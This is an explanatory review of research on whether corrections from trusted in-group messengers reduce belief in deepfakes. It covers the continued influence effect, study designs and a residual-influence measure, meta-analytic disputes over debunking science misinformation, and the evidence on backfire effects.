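# Do corrections from trusted in-group voices undo belief in deepfakes?

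## What is being asked, and how the answer is measured

A deepfake is synthetic video or audio that shows a person saying or doing something they never said or did. Synthetic media is the wider class of images, audio or video generated or altered with AI. In March 2022, during the war in Ukraine, a crude deepfake showed the country's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to surrender. Election officials also have to plan for deepfakes in campaigns.

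When such a fake spreads, a common proposal is to have someone the audience already trusts correct it, such as a politician of their own party, a preacher of their own faith, or a friend in the same chat group. Aspen Digital's *Deepfaked Public Figures* (2024), a checklist of election risks, recommends a version of this, in which news media and civil society groups equip existing community leaders with information and messaging. Psychologists give similar advice about false claims in general. Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2020) advise communicators in *The Debunking Handbook 2020* to choose a messenger the target group trusts. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) say that corrections succeed most when they come from trusted sources,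 including religious, political and community leaders.

The psychologists' advice rests mainly on research about claims that people read. Aspen Digital's advice is about deepfakes but includes no tests of its recommendations. It is an open question whether a trusted voice works as well against a video, which appears to show people the event itself, as it does against a written claim.

### Terms

A correction, or debunking, is any message telling people that a claim or video is false. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* distinguishes a retraction, which only states that the earlier information was incorrect, from a refutation, which also explains why. A fact-check is a refutation, usually from journalists, that people see after the falsehood.

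A warning is a notice, shown before or alongside a video, that the video is or may be fake. A warned viewer can watch with suspicion from the start, whereas a corrected viewer has already taken in the scene and has to revise their impression of it. An experiment on warnings is therefore only indirect evidence about corrections.

The messenger is the person or body that delivers the correction. In-group messengers share an identity that matters to the viewer, such as party, religion or chat group, and out-group messengers do not. One person can be both. A Catholic Republican who corrects a fake for a Catholic Democrat is in-group by faith and out-group by party, and the effect of the correction may depend heavily on which identity the viewer has in mind.

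Many deceptive videos involve no AI. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, tried several ways of falsely presenting Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as saying that she primarily welcomes Christian refugees. They put a false caption on a genuine interview clip to make a decontextualised video. They also spliced in audio from her other interviews to make a cheapfake, a video doctored with ordinary editing such as cutting, slowing down or speeding up. For the deepfake, they had a voice imitator record new words and used an app to fit von der Leyen's lips to them.

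### What "undoing belief" can mean

Suppose a deepfake shows a mayor admitting to a bribe. A viewer may think that the recording is genuine (authenticity), that the mayor took the bribe (event belief), and that the mayor is dishonest and should not hold office (attitude). A correction could change any one of these without changing the others.

Whether a video is authentic and whether the event it shows took place are separate questions. A viewer can correctly judge a recording genuine and still be wrong about the event if the video is shown out of context. The opposite case, a fake recording, matters more here. Learning that a confession is fake removes the evidence it seemed to give, but it does not prove the person shown innocent. The reasonable response is to return to one's earlier opinion, which for a stranger is probably little or none. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake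 videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) asked about authenticity and guilt separately. They showed people a deepfake of a fictional local official, John Carter, apparently filmed in secret in a bar while admitting to a bribe. They then asked whether Carter was guilty of a crime and whether the video was a deepfake, each on a seven-point scale with the midpoint "impossible to say". The first experiment also asked whether he was suitable for a public position. The question about guilt showed that many people who accepted the video was fake still judged Carter guilty, although some of them may simply have been following the story as the experimenters told it.

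Weikmann and colleagues also use separate scales for how credible the video seemed, whether viewers held the false belief, and how they rated von der Leyen's integrity. They found that a video could score low on credibility and still shift the belief.

Attitude is the loosest of the three. Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, ran three experiments on negative political information, a year before the first recorded deepfake, and found that the information continued to shape attitudes after a correction had effectively discredited it. Part of Thorson's explanation, as *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* summarises it, is that people keep a running tally of feeling about a person or group. An accusation provokes a strong reaction and lowers the tally a lot, while a dry factual correction provokes a weaker reaction and only partly restores it. Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in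 *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, look at the conclusions people draw about character. Their participants read a news article about a fictional fraud, half of them then read a correction, and the researchers asked what sort of person the subject of the article was. On this account, a reader who has concluded that someone is dishonest may not reconsider when the story proves false.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. Lewandowsky and colleagues give the example of someone who hears that a relative got food poisoning at a restaurant, later accepts that this was wrong, and avoids the restaurant anyway. This person would reject the claim if asked about it directly, but it would still affect their answer if asked where they would like to have dinner. According to *Would I lie to you?*, people often rely more on a corrected falsehood when researchers measure belief with indirect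 questions like this. A study that only asks "do you believe this?" will probably make corrections look more effective than they are.

### The experiment that can answer the question

Researchers cannot learn much by comparing people who happened to see a correction with people who did not. As van der Linden and colleagues point out, people inclined to believe a falsehood tend to avoid its correction, so the corrected group would be more sceptical from the start. Random assignment removes this difference on average. The design that fits the question has three groups:

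1. People who never see the video.
2. People who see the video and no correction.
3. People who see the video and then the correction.

Everyone answers the same questions. The gap between the no-video and video-only groups measures the damage the fake did. The gap between the video-only and corrected groups measures how much of that damage the correction repaired, and any gap between the corrected and no-video groups is the damage that remains.

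*Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues, 2021) shows how to measure a correction's effect, using written news stories, including one about a minibus accident. One comparison group read a misleading detail that was never corrected, and another read a version without it. Both got a filler message where the other participants got a correction. If corrected readers answer like those who never saw the detail, the correction has removed its influence. If they answer like the uncorrected readers, the correction has had no effect. Kan and colleagues note that such studies often lack the group that never saw the detail.

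Deepfake research has had the same gap. Clark and Lewandowsky reviewed earlier experiments on warnings and found that none had a true control group. Researchers had only compared warned and unwarned viewers of the same fake. Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment adds a control group, though it tests a warning rather than a correction. The control group watched the genuine version of the bar scene with slot-machine noise drowning out the incriminating words, so they saw Carter but heard nothing about a bribe. Only 48 people were in that group, 37 saw the deepfake without a warning, and 34 saw it with a specific warning, so the averages are fairly rough.

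Some studies have a decent reason for leaving out the video-only group. In the first experiment of *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, all 588 participants got a correction because the correction was part of the debriefing for another study, which had to correct the real-world misinformation it had used. The researchers could therefore compare correction formats but could not measure how much good any of them did.

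Deepfake studies also need a comparison group that gets the same falsehood in another form, such as text. Without one, nobody can tell whether an effect comes from the deepfake or from the claim inside it. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed 22 studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour, and criticised many for lacking such a group.

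To test whether the messenger matters, researchers have to give some participants a correction from an in-group messenger and others the same correction, word for word, from a neutral or out-group messenger. *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively* comes close to this design. Its 1,596 participants saw a simulated Facebook feed with no misinformation, a misinformation post alone, or a misinformation post along with corrective content. That content came from either the World Health Organization or an ordinary user, and appeared either before or after the misinformation. The study therefore compared an expert body with a stranger, and the misinformation was a written post rather than a deepfake. To test in-group corrections, the experimenters would have needed to know something about who the participants were and choose a corrector to match.

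### Residual influence

Residual influence is the share of the falsehood's original effect that remains after the correction:

R = (C − B) / (U − B)

B is the average judgement among people who never saw the falsehood, U is the average among those who saw it without a correction, and C is the average among those who saw it and then the correction.

In an invented example, people rate how likely it is that the mayor took the bribe, from 1 (certainly not) to 7 (certainly). Those who never saw the video average 2.0, those who saw only the video average 5.0, and those who saw the video and a correction average 3.2. Then R = (3.2 − 2.0) / (5.0 − 2.0) = 1.2 / 3.0 = 0.4, so the correction removed 60% of the effect and left 40%.

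Without the no-video group, the researchers would know only that the correction lowered belief from 5.0 to 3.2, a drop of 1.8 points. They could not tell how much of the video's effect remained. If people who never saw the video would also have averaged 3.2, perhaps because the mayor already had a shady reputation, R is 0 and the correction undid the whole effect. If they would have averaged 1.0, R is 2.2 / 4.0, or 0.55, and more than half the effect remains.

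The same formula can also measure how much the messenger adds. If a correction from a politician of the viewer's own party gave an average of 2.9 instead of 3.2, R would be 0.3. The correction would remove six tenths of the original effect whoever delivered it, and shared party would remove one more tenth. A headline reading "in-group corrections work" could describe that result but would leave out that nearly all of the reduction came from the correction itself.

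R has to be calculated separately for event belief and for attitude, since it can be near 0 for one and near 1 for the other. It makes little sense for authenticity, because people who never saw the video have no opinion on whether it is genuine. (Clark and Lewandowsky could ask their control group about authenticity only because that group had watched a muffled version.) If the fake had little effect, U − B is close to zero and small sampling errors cause large changes in R. An R above 1 means that corrected people believe the falsehood more than uncorrected people do.

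R can also be negative. Porter, Velez and Wood (2023), in *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, randomly assigned 10,600 people to see no misinformation, misinformation about vaccines, or misinformation followed by a fact-check. On a four-point scale of accuracy, the misinformation lowered scores by 0.09 points and the fact-checks raised them by 0.16, so corrected people ended up better informed than those who had seen neither. The likely reason is that people had met the falsehoods before the experiment, since 51% of the control group already agreed that the Gates Foundation stood to make enormous profits from the vaccines. Clark and Lewandowsky avoided this problem by making their own fakes of fictional people. But nobody has any party loyalty to a fictional person such as John Carter, and party loyalty is a large part of what the proposal about trusted messengers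 is meant to address.

Many studies report Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. Weikmann and colleagues, for example, found that viewers rated von der Leyen's integrity at 3.54 after the deepfake and 4.06 after the authentic video, with a standard deviation of 1.75 in both groups, so d = 0.52 / 1.75 = 0.30. Since d compares only two groups, a study can report a large d for a correction without giving a way to calculate R. In the mayor example, with a standard deviation of 1.8, the correction would have d = 1.0, which is large by the usual standards, but 40% of the damage would remain.

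### From the fake to a lasting change of mind

In the real world, a trusted messenger can undo belief in a deepfake only if the correction reaches people who saw the fake. Reach is the share of those people who also see the correction. Viewers then weigh who is speaking, and their belief that the event happened and their attitudes may shift by different amounts. Those shifts may last or fade.

Most experiments cover only the middle of this. Porter and colleagues required participants to watch the videos before moving on, and they acknowledge that people don't normally encounter fact-checks this way. An R from such a study describes people who have already seen the correction.

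Evidence on how people weigh the speaker comes mostly from written claims, while evidence on deepfakes comes mostly from warnings and corrections that carry no group identity. Clark and Lewandowsky's warning appeared to come from the social media platform. They leave to future work whether one from a fact-checker, the police or a government would have worked better, and don't list a party colleague or priest among the possible sources.

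To see whether effects lasted, Porter and colleagues questioned participants again about two weeks later in seven of their ten countries. Such follow-ups are rare in deepfake research. In the studies that Ching and colleagues reviewed, at least ten experiments questioned viewers immediately after the video.

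## How a correction works and how much false belief survives it

People can accept that a claim is false and still reason as though it were true. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Most of what they know about its size and causes comes from studies of written stories and claims.

### The warehouse fire

The classic demonstration comes from the University of Michigan. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students a booklet about the investigation of a warehouse fire. It had 13 short messages, one to a page, and the students had instructions not to turn back. There were three groups:

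1. The late-correction group read in message 5 that a storage closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. In message 12 they read that, according to a police investigator, the closet had been empty before the fire.
2. The immediate-correction group read the same claim in message 5, but the correction followed straight away in message 6.
3. The control group read in message 5 that the closet was empty, and never read anything about paint or gas.

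The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions were about facts from the story. Ten more needed some guesswork, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. Carelessly stored paint and gas cylinders would be a natural answer to both, but only if they had been there.

| Group | References to the paint and gas, per student | Answers that fit carelessly stored materials, per student |
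|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Immediate correction | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Late correction | 2.7 | 3.5 |

Both corrected groups mentioned the paint and gas about three times as often as the control group did, even though everyone in the late-correction group and 91% of the immediate-correction group recalled the correction accurately.

The experiment had no group that read about the paint and never saw a correction, so it shows that some influence remained but can't be used to calculate R, the share that remained. Later experiments of this type with such a group have typically found that a plain retraction at most halves the references to the falsehood.

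Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers. Those who had read the falsehood and then its correction gave, on average, 21.7 of their 60 points to answers involving the closet's supposed contents, and the control group gave 15.8. Someone with no opinion who split the points evenly would give 15. The difference was d = 0.69, less than half the 1.52 they quote for the original. With so few people, the true value could be from about 0.1 to 1.3, so the replication is better evidence that the effect exists than of how big it is.

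### Why the falsehood survives

Johnson and Seifert concluded that readers can use the paint and gas to make sense of the fire both before and after they read that the closet was empty. An older idea was that the difficulty lies in editing memory: readers draw conclusions from the paint, for instance that the owners were careless, and can't find and cancel all of them when the correction arrives. If that were the whole problem, a correction on the very next page should have worked better than a later one, because those readers had almost no time to draw conclusions, but it did not.

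There are two main explanations of why people keep relying on information after it has been corrected. The first is that people build a causal account of an event as they read, which psychologists call a mental model, and the correction never becomes part of it. The paint and gas explain the explosions, the toxic fumes and the heat of the fire, and the correction removes this explanation without replacing it. People would often rather keep a complete but wrong account than a correct but incomplete one, according to *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of ways to counter misinformation.

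The other explanation is that the falsehood and the correction compete in memory. Laurent and colleagues describe the falsehood as coming to mind unprompted, while the correction takes effort to retrieve. A question about explosions, for example, automatically brings paint and gas to mind but doesn't particularly remind people that a closet was empty. This would explain how students could report the correction when asked about it but ignore it when thinking about an insurance claim.

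Both explanations predict that a correction will work better if it supplies another cause. In a fuller 1994 paper, Johnson and Seifert found that an alternative that took over the falsehood's role in the story reduced the falsehood's influence. Laurent and colleagues suggest that the correction in the warehouse story could have added that the fire was a criminal act. Arson fills the gap in the reader's mental model, and it also gives the reader something else to recall when asked about the cause. We therefore can't tell from the success of alternatives which explanation is right.

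An experiment by Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) gives some support to the recall explanation. Their control group read only the correction, which mentioned the paint and gas that the closet had reportedly contained. These readers brought up the paint and gas as often as people who had first read about them as fact. Connor Desai and Reimers concluded that merely mentioning something can be enough to influence people. Laurent and colleagues reply that the result could equally mean that the correction had worked completely, since some readers will think of flammable materials unprompted. Their objection seems right, and a group that never read about paint or gas would have settled the question.

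If the mental-model explanation is right, a falsehood that explains nothing else in the story should be easier to give up. Some studies of claims about people fit this. *Did he or didn't he?*, a paper on false accusations, describes an experiment by Ecker and Rodricks in which participants read a list of mostly ordinary things a fictional student had done. For some participants, the list included slapping his girlfriend. When the researchers retracted that item, participants revised their opinion of him completely. Several other studies found the same for strangers with no tie to a particular group, but the evidence is mixed overall. In Thorson's experiments on political information, attitudes did not fully recover. Either result is possible for the mayor's bribe in the earlier example. The bribe explains nothing else that most viewers know about him, but he is a politician, and some viewers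 will have reasons to find it plausible.

The closest equivalent to an alternative cause for a deepfake is probably an account of who made the video and why. That explains how a recording of the confession can exist if the mayor never confessed.

### How much survives on average

*Debunking*, a meta-analysis by Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), combined 52 effect sizes from experiments on misinformation. The debunking effect, the difference in belief between corrected and uncorrected people, was d = 1.14 to 1.33. The persistence effect, the difference between corrected people and those who had never encountered the false claim, was d = 0.75 to 1.06. Both are large by the usual standards, so corrections reduced false belief substantially but left much of it in place.

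These two numbers give a rough value for R. In the notation used earlier, the debunking effect is (U − C) / s and the persistence effect is (C − B) / s, where s is the standard deviation. Added together they make (U − B) / s, the whole effect of the falsehood, so

R = persistence / (debunking + persistence)

This gives an estimate that about 40% of the falsehood's influence survived the correction. The same meta-analysis measured the effect of the misinformation directly, at d = 2.41 to 3.08, and dividing persistence by that effect gives a little over 30%. The two estimates differ because not every study measured every effect. Overall, between 30% and 45% of the influence seems to have survived.

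Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, combined 65 studies and found that corrections had a moderate effect (r = 0.35, equivalent to d ≈ 0.75). Corrections worked much better on falsehoods that researchers had invented for the experiment (r = 0.48) than on ones already circulating in the world (r = 0.14). They also worked better in health (r = 0.27) than in politics (r = 0.15). The warehouse fire is an invented falsehood that nobody has a prior opinion about, so it is the kind that is easiest to correct.

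*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports a more recent experiment with about 620 people, in which a misleading article affected readers' reasoning about equally whether it was attributed to AI or to a human. A message beforehand meant to lower trust in AI did not significantly reduce the article's influence, but a correction afterwards did. Ecker and colleagues (2024) say that corrections generally reduce belief in a specific claim more than training people in advance to spot misinformation does. Both findings concern written falsehoods, not synthetic media.

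### The dispute over science misinformation

In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, who had both worked on the 2017 meta-analysis, published another, on misinformation about scientific subjects such as vaccines and climate change. They wrote in its abstract that attempts to debunk such claims were "on average, not successful". The average effect, from 205 effect sizes, was d = 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.43. That interval includes zero, so the result was not statistically significant. They later corrected mistakes in how they had coded some effects. The new average, from 245 effect sizes in 75 studies, was d = 0.11, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.26.

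This d doesn't measure what the 2017 figure measured, though someone who reads only the abstract would probably conclude that corrections do nothing for science misinformation. Chan and Albarracín (2025) explain in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that they started with two effects, the correction effect, which the 2017 paper called the debunking effect, and the persistence effect. They put a minus sign in front of every persistence effect and averaged the two sets together, and they now call that average the debunking effect. A value of zero means that the corrections removed as much of the falsehood's influence as they left behind.

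In the mayor example, the correction removed 60% of the video's effect, with a correction effect of d = 1.0 and a persistence effect of d = 0.67. The average of 1.0 and −0.67 is 0.17, so a correction that undid most of the damage would score about the same as the average that Chan and Albarracín reported as unsuccessful. Very different corrections can also get the same score. If one falsehood shifts opinion by 0.2 standard deviations and its correction removes all of that shift, while another shifts opinion by 2.0 and its correction removes 55%, both corrections score 0.1, even though the second leaves a shift of 0.9 standard deviations.

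Averaging how much a correction reduces false belief with how much false belief remains can hide the correction's effect. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4* on the research-methods blog Data Colada, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. He says nobody would average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect. When he separated the two kinds of effect in the corrected data, he got d = 0.48 for correction and −0.39 for persistence, both clearly different from zero. The combined figure was slightly positive partly because the dataset had more correction effects than persistence effects. With equal numbers, it would have been about 0.05.

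Butler, DeGutis and colleagues made the same criticism in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (October 2025), which appeared in the same journal as the meta-analysis. They attributed the null result to "inappropriate pooling" of two different effects. They also estimated that 35% of the papers citing the meta-analysis used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect on science misinformation.

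Chan and Albarracín give two main reasons for pooling correction effects with persistence effects. First, only 28% of the experiments measured both, so pooling let them use all the studies. The extra data helps with their main, preregistered aim of finding out what makes corrections work better or worse. Second, pooling roughly balanced the gaps that publication bias seemed to have left. Studies in which corrections did little seemed to be missing from the correction effects, and studies in which little of the falsehood persisted seemed to be missing from the persistence effects.

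Publication bias is a good reason to distrust the separate averages, since both may be too high. But it doesn't make the combined figure's meaning any clearer, because that figure still averages two different quantities even if their errors cancel in a plot. A negative debunking effect would only mean that more than half of the falsehood's influence had survived, which can happen even when a correction helps, though Chan and Albarracín write that it would signal a backfire.

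Chan and Albarracín's reply to Simmons is more convincing about what they had claimed. They say the null result is not evidence that corrections fail, and they give separate figures of d = 0.39 for correction and −0.34 for persistence. (Simmons used a different statistical model.) They count debunking as successful only if it eliminates a misconception, whereas Butler and colleagues count a correction as successful if people who see it believe the falsehood less than they otherwise would.

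Butler and colleagues and Simmons have the stronger argument about what the words ordinarily mean. A reader who sees that debunking was "not successful" will take it to mean that corrections don't work, and many did. Chan and Albarracín reviewed the 52 citing papers and accepted only six as examples of the mistake, but their own table marks at least 17 as using the meta-analysis to claim that corrections are ineffective. They excluded most of the others because those papers had cited the debunking effect instead of the correction effect, which is the confusion Butler and colleagues had criticized.

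The two sides are close on substance. Butler and colleagues accept that corrections rarely eliminate a falsehood's influence, and Chan and Albarracín accept that corrections reduce it. Calculated from the separate figures, R is about 0.45 with either Chan and Albarracín's numbers or Simmons's. That is not far from the 2017 result, although the effects are much smaller. Misinformation about science may move people less in the first place, perhaps because they already have opinions about it, and corrections may then undo a similar share. Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, who are on opposite sides, also both co-wrote the American Psychological Association statement that van der Linden and colleagues published that same month.

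Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) re-analysed the data for the Institute for Replication, a network that checks published research. In *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, they used the original data and code and got the same main result, an effect that was not statistically significant. The effect became significant when they used other methods of combining the studies.

Simmons also thinks that the studies are too different, and some of them too poor, for any average to mean much, and he tells readers not to cite his own separate figures either. An R of 0.45 is open to the same objection, particularly because most of the experiments behind it measured only one of the two effects. It is a rough guide to the size of the problem and can't predict what a given correction will do. Readers interested in one kind of falsehood will learn more from experiments on that kind.

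The comparisons between types of correction are probably more useful than the average, but they rely on differences between studies and so can't establish causes. Corrections worked better when they were detailed and when the subject was not politically polarised. In *Research identifies factors that make correcting misinformation about science more successful*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release about the 2023 paper, Chan advises writing corrections on polarised subjects to fit the recipient's politics. This advice is about wording, and the meta-analysis did not test the effect of having someone from the recipient's own party deliver the correction.

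### Fading and repetition

Studies have found different results on how long the benefit of a correction lasts. Porter and Wood (2021) tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom and could still detect most of the effects more than two weeks later. Carey, Guess and colleagues (2022) found that fact-checks of Covid-19 claims in the United States, Britain and Canada reduced false beliefs at first, but the reductions did not last into later rounds of the survey, even for people who had seen fact-checks repeatedly. The subject may explain some of the difference, since people kept hearing claims about Covid-19 every day.

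The benefit of a correction may shrink because corrected people drift back towards the falsehood or because uncorrected people forget it. Suppose that a month after the mayor's video, those who saw only the video have fallen from 5.0 to 3.6 on the seven-point scale, while those who also saw the correction have stayed at 3.2. The gap has shrunk from 1.8 points to 0.4, even though the corrected group has not moved back towards the falsehood. If a study reported only the gap, the correction would seem to have worn off. Comparing corrected people with a group that never saw the video would show whether they had really moved back.

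The recall explanation would predict relapse, because people have to remember the correction, while the falsehood only has to feel familiar. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* found that the size and consistency of belief changes varied between individuals. It suggests that this may depend on how well people store the false and true details together in memory, and that those whose attention lapses more often may benefit less. The study was not designed to test either idea. A 2025 report by the US National Academies, which Chan and Albarracín quote, concludes that detailed corrections tend to last longer than simple true-or-false labels.

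Repeating a correction helps up to a point. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2011) used a version of the warehouse story and varied how often participants read the falsehood and its retraction. When the falsehood had been repeated, repeating the retraction reduced its influence. But even repeated retractions did not eliminate the influence of a falsehood that people had read only once. Someone who has watched a fake several times would therefore probably need to see the correction more than once, and the fake would probably still have some influence.

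## Whether corrections backfire

In the 2010s, many journalists and fact-checkers worried that their corrections strengthened false beliefs. Such an effect would make a correction harmful, while one that removes only part of a false belief is still worth making. Both the worry and the evidence against it come from studies of written claims, not deepfakes.

It is easy to confuse backfire with milder disappointments. In the mayor example, where people who saw only the video averaged 5.0, a correction that left the average at 5.0 would have failed, and only one that raised it above 5.0 would have backfired. A correction that works at first and then fades has not backfired either. The difference matters in practice, because a fading correction calls for repetition and a backfiring one calls for silence. (Vague warnings that make people doubt genuine videos do a different kind of harm.)

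### The 2010 experiments

In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) tested whether fact-checks inside news stories reduce false beliefs. They gave students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest mock articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. Randomly chosen students got a version that also corrected the claim.

In the first experiment, in autumn 2005, 130 students read about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists, which could suggest that Iraq had banned weapons. The correction reported the CIA's conclusion that Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons and no programme to make them. Students then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that Iraq had had the weapons but that Saddam was able to hide or destroy them just before American troops arrived.

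Among the 33 conservatives, 64% of those who read a correction agreed with the statement, compared with 32% of those who did not. Among the other 97 students, the difference was in the intended direction, with 13% agreeing with a correction and 22% without one.

In spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment with 197 students and added other claims. The table shows how the correction affected the side they expected to resist it.

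| Claim | Year | Side expected to resist | Result on that side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had banned weapons | 2005 | Conservatives | Backfire: 32% agreed without the correction, 64% with it |
| Iraq had banned weapons (simpler question) | 2006 | Conservatives | The correction reduced belief |
| Bush's tax cuts raised government revenue | 2006 | Conservatives | Backfire: 36% agreed without the correction, 67% with it |
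| Bush banned stem cell research | 2006 | Liberals | No significant change |

A further experiment, on a claim from Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, found nothing significant. Backfire therefore appeared in two experiments out of five.

Nyhan and Reifler looked for a backfire effect again in the 2006 Iraq data by singling out the 34 students who thought Iraq was the country's most important problem. Only eight of them were right of centre. The correction didn't reduce belief among the most committed conservatives, but the apparent rise in belief was not statistically significant. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledged that this analysis "pushes the data to the limit".

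They also varied the messenger slightly in 2006, by randomly labelling the articles as from the *New York Times* or Fox News. The label made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the messenger doesn't matter, since readers can easily overlook a name at the top of a page, and the sources quoted in the article stayed the same.

The statistical model behind the 2005 result places students on a scale from −3 (very liberal) to +3 (very conservative) and fits a straight line:

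effect of the correction on belief = 0.24 + 0.36 × ideology

By this formula, the correction lowers belief by about 0.8 points among the very liberal and raises it by about 1.3 points among the very conservative. The statistics professor Sainani re-analysed the data, which Nyhan had posted online, and discussed her findings with Nuzzo, also a statistics professor, in a 2025 episode of the podcast *Normal Curves*. She reproduced the model, but found that most of the backfire came from ten students who called themselves conservative. The five who had read the correction averaged 4.2 and the five who hadn't averaged 2.8. Only four students called themselves very conservative, and none of them had read the correction, so the rise of 1.3 points for that group is an extrapolation.

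Groups of five are too small to tell us much. If conservatives' answers vary with a standard deviation of 1.2 points and the correction does nothing, two groups of five would still differ by 1.4 points or more about one time in fifteen. The researchers also had several topics and subgroups in which such a gap could appear. But the pattern didn't rest on those ten students alone, since centrists and mild conservatives who read the correction also averaged about half a point higher than those who didn't.

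The wording may also have contributed to the backfire. The 2005 correction mentioned that Saddam had decided in the 1990s to destroy known stockpiles, and the statement that students rated said, in part, that he had been able to hide or destroy weapons just before the invasion. A hurried reader could have taken the correction as support for the statement. In 2006 the researchers removed the detail about the stockpiles and the part of the statement about hiding or destroying weapons, and the backfire disappeared. However, the wording can't easily explain why only some students believed the false claim more after the correction. Nyhan and Reifler suggest other reasons for the different result in 2006, including that the Bush administration had moved away from weapons as the reason for war.

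### Why the result spread

The *Washington Post* covered the Iraq result before the paper came out, as Nyhan noted in a blog post, *Corrections research in Washington Post*. The newspaper made clear that the rise was among conservatives. A 2008 blog post on The Spokesman-Review's website, *The Power of Misinformation*, said that people in general become more convinced of a falsehood when they see it refuted. Altmetric lists 113 news outlets and 20 Wikipedia pages that have mentioned *When Corrections Fail*.

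The result seemed to explain why some false beliefs last so long. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans, including 51% of Republicans, still believed that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. A poll like this can't show backfire, because it doesn't measure who saw a correction or what they would have believed without one. Nyhan (2021) writes in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that readers wrongly took the 2010 paper to show that all corrections are counterproductive, or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs persist. The 2010 paper probably encouraged the first conclusion a little, because its abstract reports "several instances" of backfire without mentioning how small the subgroups were.

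### Threat and familiarity

Researchers have proposed two ways a correction could backfire. The first, worldview backfire, comes from a threat to something a person cares about. Wittenberg and Berinsky (2020), in *Misinformation and Its Correction*, attribute it to motivated reasoning, in which people readily accept evidence for the conclusion they want and think up arguments against the rest. Someone who thinks of enough counterarguments could end up with more reasons to believe the falsehood than before. On this account, backfire should occur among committed people, perhaps especially when the other side delivers the correction.

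Familiarity backfire comes from repetition rather than commitment. A correction usually has to restate the falsehood, and people are more inclined to believe statements they have met before. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, give the example of the message that the Covid-19 vaccine will not alter your DNA, which still links the vaccine to altered DNA. If people later remember the link but forget the "not", the correction has done harm. This could happen to anyone, and it should get worse with time.

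The evidence most often cited for familiarity backfire is an unpublished 2007 study of a leaflet listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Norbert Schwarz, who co-wrote the study, wrote in a review that people who read the leaflet later had less favourable attitudes to vaccination, and less intention to get vaccinated, than people who read nothing. Sainani found a draft of the study in a web archive, and its results don't support that summary. Leaflet readers rated the vaccine's importance at 3 out of 9 and the others rated it at 4, but the difference was not significant. Intention to get vaccinated was 3.2 among leaflet readers and 3.1 among the others. The draft may not be the final version, but the results would have had to change a great deal to match the review.

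A 2017 experiment in *PLOS ONE* seemed to be better evidence that corrections backfire, but its groups apparently differed from the start. Students read a booklet of myths and facts about the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, and a week later they agreed more than a control group that vaccines cause autism. Sainani found in the data that the control group had been much less hesitant about vaccines before the experiment began. Of the 134 students, 14 had dropped out, yet exactly 30 remained in each of the four groups, which random assignment would be unlikely to produce. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) reran the experiment with 383 participants and an improved design, as Sainani and Nuzzo report, and found no backfire. The apparent difference between the original groups makes this failed replication more informative than usual.

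### Larger tests of worldview backfire

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran the largest test of whether corrections backfire. In five experiments, about 10,100 people read misleading statements by American politicians of both parties on 52 issues, with or without corrections. There was no backfire on any issue, according to The Logic of Science's *Is the "backfire effect" real?*, a review of the evidence. Corrections significantly shifted liberals towards the facts on 85% of the issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%, according to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018). On the remaining nine or so issues, conservatives as a group showed no clear movement, so the corrections either failed or had effects too small to detect.

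According to Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, an earlier draft of the same work covered 36 issues and 8,100 people and found one backfire, on the claim about weapons in Iraq. A simpler phrasing of the correction removed the effect, which makes it more likely that the wording contributed to the 2005 result.

In *The limitations of the backfire effect* (2017), the political scientist Kathryn Haglin replicated a different study by Nyhan and Reifler, from 2015, on correcting a flu vaccine myth. The replication, which was part of a larger study, did not reproduce the backfire.

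Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three survey experiments, two with online workers and one with a nationally representative sample. They gave people evidence or arguments against their existing views and found no sign that this strengthened those views, even in conditions that theory suggested would favour it. The experiments cover persuasion in general, not only corrections of falsehoods, but they test the same mechanism, in which people argue themselves further into a position when someone challenges it.

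Nyhan and Reifler then joined Wood and Porter to study a correction of a statement Donald Trump made about crime. The correction reduced false beliefs among supporters of both presidential candidates.

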